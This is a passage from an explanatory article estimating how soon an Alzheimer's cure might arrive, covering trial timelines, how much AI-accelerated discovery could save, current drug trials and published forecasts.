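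A drug that stopped the decline would be much easier to sell, and a safe pill would need fewer clinics and scans. AI might help chemists design either one. For now, investors have to use lecanemab to estimate what an Alzheimer's drug can earn. Its sales are currently about $860 million a year. At that rate, they would take six and a half years to match the estimated $5.6 billion cost of developing an Alzheimer's drug, before any other costs.

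## How soon could a cure arrive?

A new Alzheimer's drug that entered its first human trial in December 2026 and moved at the usual pace would win approval in late 2037. Faster recruitment and review could bring that forward to late 2033. But most drugs fail, so the date of a cure also depends on how many candidates companies test and how good they are. The earliest important result is due in late 2027, from a trial testing whether treatment before symptoms appear delays the disease.

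### What a tenfold speed-up in discovery saves

ITIF puts discovery and animal testing at five to six years and human trials at an average of 9.1 years. If the first part takes 5.5 years, a drug that succeeds needs 14.6 years in all. If AI made the first part ten times as fast, it would take less than seven months, and the total would fall by only about a third, to about 9.7 years. Even if discovery and animal testing were instant, the trials would still take 9.1 years.

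Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took. Halving the length of the trials without speeding up discovery would cut the total to about 10 years, which is nearly as good as making discovery ten times as fast. Doing both would cut it to about five.

The savings so far are smaller. In a Boston Consulting Group study that ITIF cites, 5 of the 15 AI-assisted drug candidates that reached human trials did so in under four years. If every drug took four years to reach trials, the whole process would still take about 13 years.

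This calculation covers a single drug that works. Patients also have to wait while other drugs fail, and AI could shorten that wait by supplying more candidates or better ones.

### How long the wait for a first success could be

Suppose that λ (lambda) candidates enter trials each year, that each has a chance p of succeeding whatever happens to the others, and that testing takes L years. An average of λp successful drugs then enter trials each year, so the first one enters after an average of 1/(λp) years. It still needs L years of testing, which gives:

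expected wait = 1/(λp) + L

If ten candidates enter trials each year, each with a 2% chance of success, a successful drug enters trials once every five years on average. With nine years of trials, the expected wait is 5 + 9 = 14 years. If AI doubled both the number of candidates and their chance of success, a successful drug would enter trials about every 15 months, and the wait would be about 10 years. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

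Ten candidates a year is close to the past rate. Cummings and colleagues counted 124 Phase 1 trials in Alzheimer's between 2002 and 2012, or about 12 a year. The rate is probably higher now. The Alzheimer's Association reports 45 drugs in Phase 1 at the start of 2026, and if each stays there for the average 25 months, about 22 enter each year. So the number of candidates per year may already have doubled, mostly without AI.

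Accounts of the latest yearly review differ on how much the pipeline has grown. The association says the number of drugs in trials has risen by 35% in ten years, while UNLV (2026), the Las Vegas university where the review's lead author works, says 40%. The Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation's *Goodes Prize Recipient Dr. Jeff Cummings' 2026 Alzheimer's Drug Pipeline Report* (2026) gives a rise from 93 to 158, or 70%.

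The 2% chance of success is harder to defend. It comes from *The Alzheimer's Pipeline Is Finally Catching Up to the Biology* by Glorioso, who runs a brain-age testing business and cites a 2022 review of Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials since 2003. That review counted aducanumab as a success, but no drug approved so far is a cure. The chance that a given candidate is a cure must therefore be well below 2%, and nobody knows how far below. The table shows how much this matters.

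| What changes | Average wait if 1 candidate in 50 is a cure | Average wait if 1 in 500 is |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (10 candidates a year, 9 years of trials) | 14 years | 59 years |
| Twice as many candidates | 11.5 years | 34 years |
| Twice as many candidates, each twice as likely to work | about 10 years | 21.5 years |
| Trials take 5 years instead of 9 | 10 years | 55 years |
| All of these together | about 6 years | 17.5 years |

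If one candidate in 50 is a cure, trials account for most of the wait, and shortening them to five years saves about as much time as doubling both the number and the quality of candidates. If only one in 500 is a cure, shorter trials barely help, but better candidates save decades. The sceptics' emphasis on slow trials is therefore most justified if good candidates are fairly common. The record suggests they are rare, in which case AI could greatly shorten the wait by finding better ones, but the sceptics doubt that it can do so without much more data from patients.

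The actual time could also be much shorter or longer than the average. In the 14-year case, there is a 10% chance that the first successful drug enters trials within about six months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 11 years to do so. Counting from December 2026, there is an 80% chance that its trials end between about 2036 and 2047.

The formula doesn't reflect that candidates based on the same idea tend to fail together. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* sorts 497 Phase 2 and Phase 3 Alzheimer's trials from 2010 to 2026 by how the treatment works. Of these, 153 targeted amyloid and 23 targeted tau. If clearing amyloid can't cure the disease, most of those 153 trials amounted to one failed attempt at a cure. The formula also holds λ and p fixed, though AI keeps improving. A drug designed in 2030 may well have a better chance than one designed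 today, but its nine years of trials would end in 2039.

The formula also assumes that no drugs are in trials yet, which makes it too pessimistic. About 115 of the 158 drugs now in trials are meant to act on the disease itself. If each had an independent 1 in 500 chance of being a cure, there would be about a 1 in 5 chance that a cure is already in trials.

### What the trials now running could show

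At the start of 2026, 36 drugs were in 54 Phase 3 trials and 84 drugs were in 89 Phase 2 trials. Eight of the Phase 3 trials and 29 of the Phase 2 trials were due to finish during the year. *Current Clinical Trials of Alzheimer's Drugs* (2026) lists another 14 Phase 3 trials that were due to finish before 2026, so more results may be coming. Only ten of all 192 trials enrolled people who had biological signs of the disease but normal thinking.

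Some of this year's results are already known. The tau drug diranersen missed its main goal in Phase 2. AR1001, a daily pill that Glorioso had hoped family doctors could prescribe, had mixed results in Phase 3, according to Psychiatric Times. The table lists some of the results still to come.

| Treatment | Participants | Results due | What they could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin, a cheap diabetes pill | 326 people with mild cognitive impairment | 2026 | Whether it slows memory loss |
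| Xanomeline with trospium (KarXT) | People with Alzheimer's who have psychosis | Possibly late 2026 | Relief of hallucinations and delusions |
| Donanemab | People with signs of Alzheimer's but no symptoms | November 2027 | Whether clearing plaques early delays symptoms |
| Donanemab | People with early symptoms | May 2028 | A more precise estimate of its benefit |
| Lecanemab, in the extension of CLARITY AD | People with early symptoms | June 2029 | Whether the benefit keeps growing |

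The metformin date comes from Glorioso and the KarXT date from Being Patient's *Trials Update*. The last two dates come from TheraRadar, an automated tracker, and are less certain. The lecanemab extension will still have no placebo group in 2029.

TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, the donanemab prevention trial that Eli Lilly started in August 2021, is the most important of these. Its registry entry, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, lists 2,996 participants. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, about 800 of them joined later for a one-year safety test of a different dosing schedule, so the main comparison involves about 2,200 people. They are aged 55 to 80, and Lilly may follow them for up to 332 weeks, more than six years.

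Jeffrey Cummings, who leads the yearly pipeline review, said in May that the trial might have results in 2026. But the registry's date is November 2027, and in September Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) still described the trial as under way.

If donanemab delays symptoms, Lilly could apply for wider approval in early 2028. After the usual 18-month review, people with plaques but no symptoms could get the drug in the second half of 2029, and a priority voucher could bring that forward to spring 2028. A drug that delays symptoms is still a treatment, not a cure, under the definition used here. Even if nobody on donanemab declined, the trial would show only that it holds the disease off for about six years, and doctors would need much longer to learn whether it does so for life.

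If donanemab clears the plaques but people still decline almost as fast as those on placebo, the case for treating amyloid earlier will be much weaker, and companies will have good reason to move money to other targets.

Other antibodies may clear plaques better. Alzheimer Europe's *TRAILRUNNER-ALZ 3 study* (2025) describes a Phase 3 trial of Lilly's remternetug, which is injected under the skin, in people with mild cognitive impairment or no symptoms. A separate trial in families with the inherited form of the disease is recruiting, according to *Sustaining Drug Discovery Amid the Limits of Alzheimer's Disease Immunotherapies*.

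Roche's trontinemab has a part that helps carry it across the blood-brain barrier. Glorioso reports that fewer than 5% of patients on it had brain swelling and that 91% had a negative amyloid scan after 28 weeks, compared with roughly 70% after 18 months of lecanemab. In an update on Manifold's *Will David Schneider-Joseph's bet about Beta Amyloids and Alzheimer's end up true*, Schneider-Joseph calculates from early data that trontinemab slowed decline by 65% on a short memory test, the MMSE. He warns that the Phase 3 result could be quite a bit worse or better. Slowing decline by 65% in Phase 3 would be about twice the best result from the approved antibodies, though patients would still get worse.

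Roche has begun recruiting for Phase 3 trials of trontinemab in people with and without symptoms. CLARITY AD took about three and a half years from its start to its main results. If a trial in patients began in early 2026 and took as long, its main results would come in mid-2029. A prevention trial of average length that began at the same time would finish in early 2034.

Phase 3 of diranersen has not begun. If it started in mid-2027 and took as long as CLARITY AD, its results would arrive around the end of 2030. Volpe reports that after two years, the gap between treated patients and the comparison group on the ADAS-Cog13 thinking test had also widened, to 54%. But Bhandari, the neurologist Volpe interviewed, stresses that people on the drug still got worse and that even the 38% slowing on the CDR-SB "is not a cure".

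Researchers discovered all these drugs before today's AI systems existed. So if trials showed before about 2033 that one of them prevents or stops Alzheimer's, little of the credit would go to AI. A drug that AI designs now would need unusually fast trials to have results before then.

### What forecasters have predicted

Dario Amodei's timetable implies a cure between about 2032 and 2038. The World Alzheimer Report 2026, from a federation of dementia associations, gives no date. It treats a cure as still far away, though a cure "feels like a more palpable prospect than ever before", according to Cassella. It compares the present with cancer research in the 1990s, when the first imperfect drugs led to better combinations and earlier treatment.

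Alzheimer's researchers have made some forecasts with dates, but only for advances short of a cure. For the USC Schaeffer Center's *Prospects for Future Advances in Alzheimer's Disease*, six American experts met in June 2017 to discuss 23 possible advances and vote on how likely each was to be in clinical use by 2037. They gave a 90% chance to drugs that act on amyloid in people with early symptoms, and such drugs arrived within six years. They gave an 85% chance to amyloid drugs that reduce the risk of the disease, which are now being tested in the TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 trial. They gave drugs to enhance cognition only a 15% chance.

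The panel's method has a fairly good record. A similar panel in 2001 gave every advance less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2021, and few arrived. Journalists were more hopeful. Fry (2015), in *Prediction*, one of Fortune's forecasts for 2016, expected a new Alzheimer's drug to offer hope soon, but the FDA did not fully approve a drug that slows the disease until 2023. But the newer panel had only six members, who voted before modern AI, so we can't use their forecasts to judge how much AI will help.

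The Forecasting Research Institute asked a much larger group about AI and drugs in *Wave 2* (2025) of LEAP, its regular survey. The group included 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events. They estimated what share of the sales of recently approved American drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. The median expert said 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. The median superforecaster said 45% in 2040. The survey had no question about Alzheimer's, and high sales would not show that a drug cures anything.

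LEAP's experts may be too cautious about AI. In the same survey, they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2027. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. This one surprise doesn't discredit the panel's other forecasts. Forecasters who expected few AI drugs by 2027 pointed to the ten years or so that drugs spend in trials and review, an obstacle that mathematics doesn't have.

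On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the question *When will a vaccine for any major neurodegenerative disease receive regulatory approval?* (2024) had a median answer of May 2033, with the middle half of the forecast running from November 2029 to June 2037. Only four people had answered. The question also covers other diseases that destroy nerve cells, and a vaccine that slowed one of these diseases without curing it could presumably count.

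The only published odds on a cure itself seem to come from Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. The wording of its questions varies a great deal:

- Manifold's *Will Alzheimer's be cured by 2040?* stood at 57% in June 2025, with 23 traders. To count as a cure, a treatment needs the FDA's approval and must halt "the deterioration in cognitive decline" in three-quarters of patients or more. Read literally, that could mean only that decline stops speeding up, but the question's author presumably meant that decline stops.
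- Manifold's *When will Alzheimers be cured* had an expected date of 2041 in November 2025, with ten traders. It requires a cure "effective for every stage of the disease", which need not be widely available.
- Manifold's *Will we have a treatment for Alzheimer's disease that halts the progression* stood at 53% in July 2025, with five traders. It requires an approved drug that slows decline by 90% over 18 months, by 2035.
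- Manifold's *By 2035, will the FDA approve a drug that slows the yearly* stood at 57% in December 2025, with eight traders. It requires a slowing of only 50%, and a drug that works only in early disease would count.

A drug that slows decline by 50% should be far more likely than one that slows it by 90%, yet the two market prices differ by only four points. With so few traders, a single bet can move the price a lot, so these odds are very weak evidence.

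No large group of forecasters appears to have published a date for an Alzheimer's cure. A good forecasting question would specify a result that a trial could show, such as no measurable decline over three years, and require separate dates for people with and without symptoms. Schneider-Joseph's prediction about amyloid drugs comes closest to this, because a randomised trial can settle it. But it is one person's forecast about one kind of drug, and the 75% slowing he expects would not be a cure.
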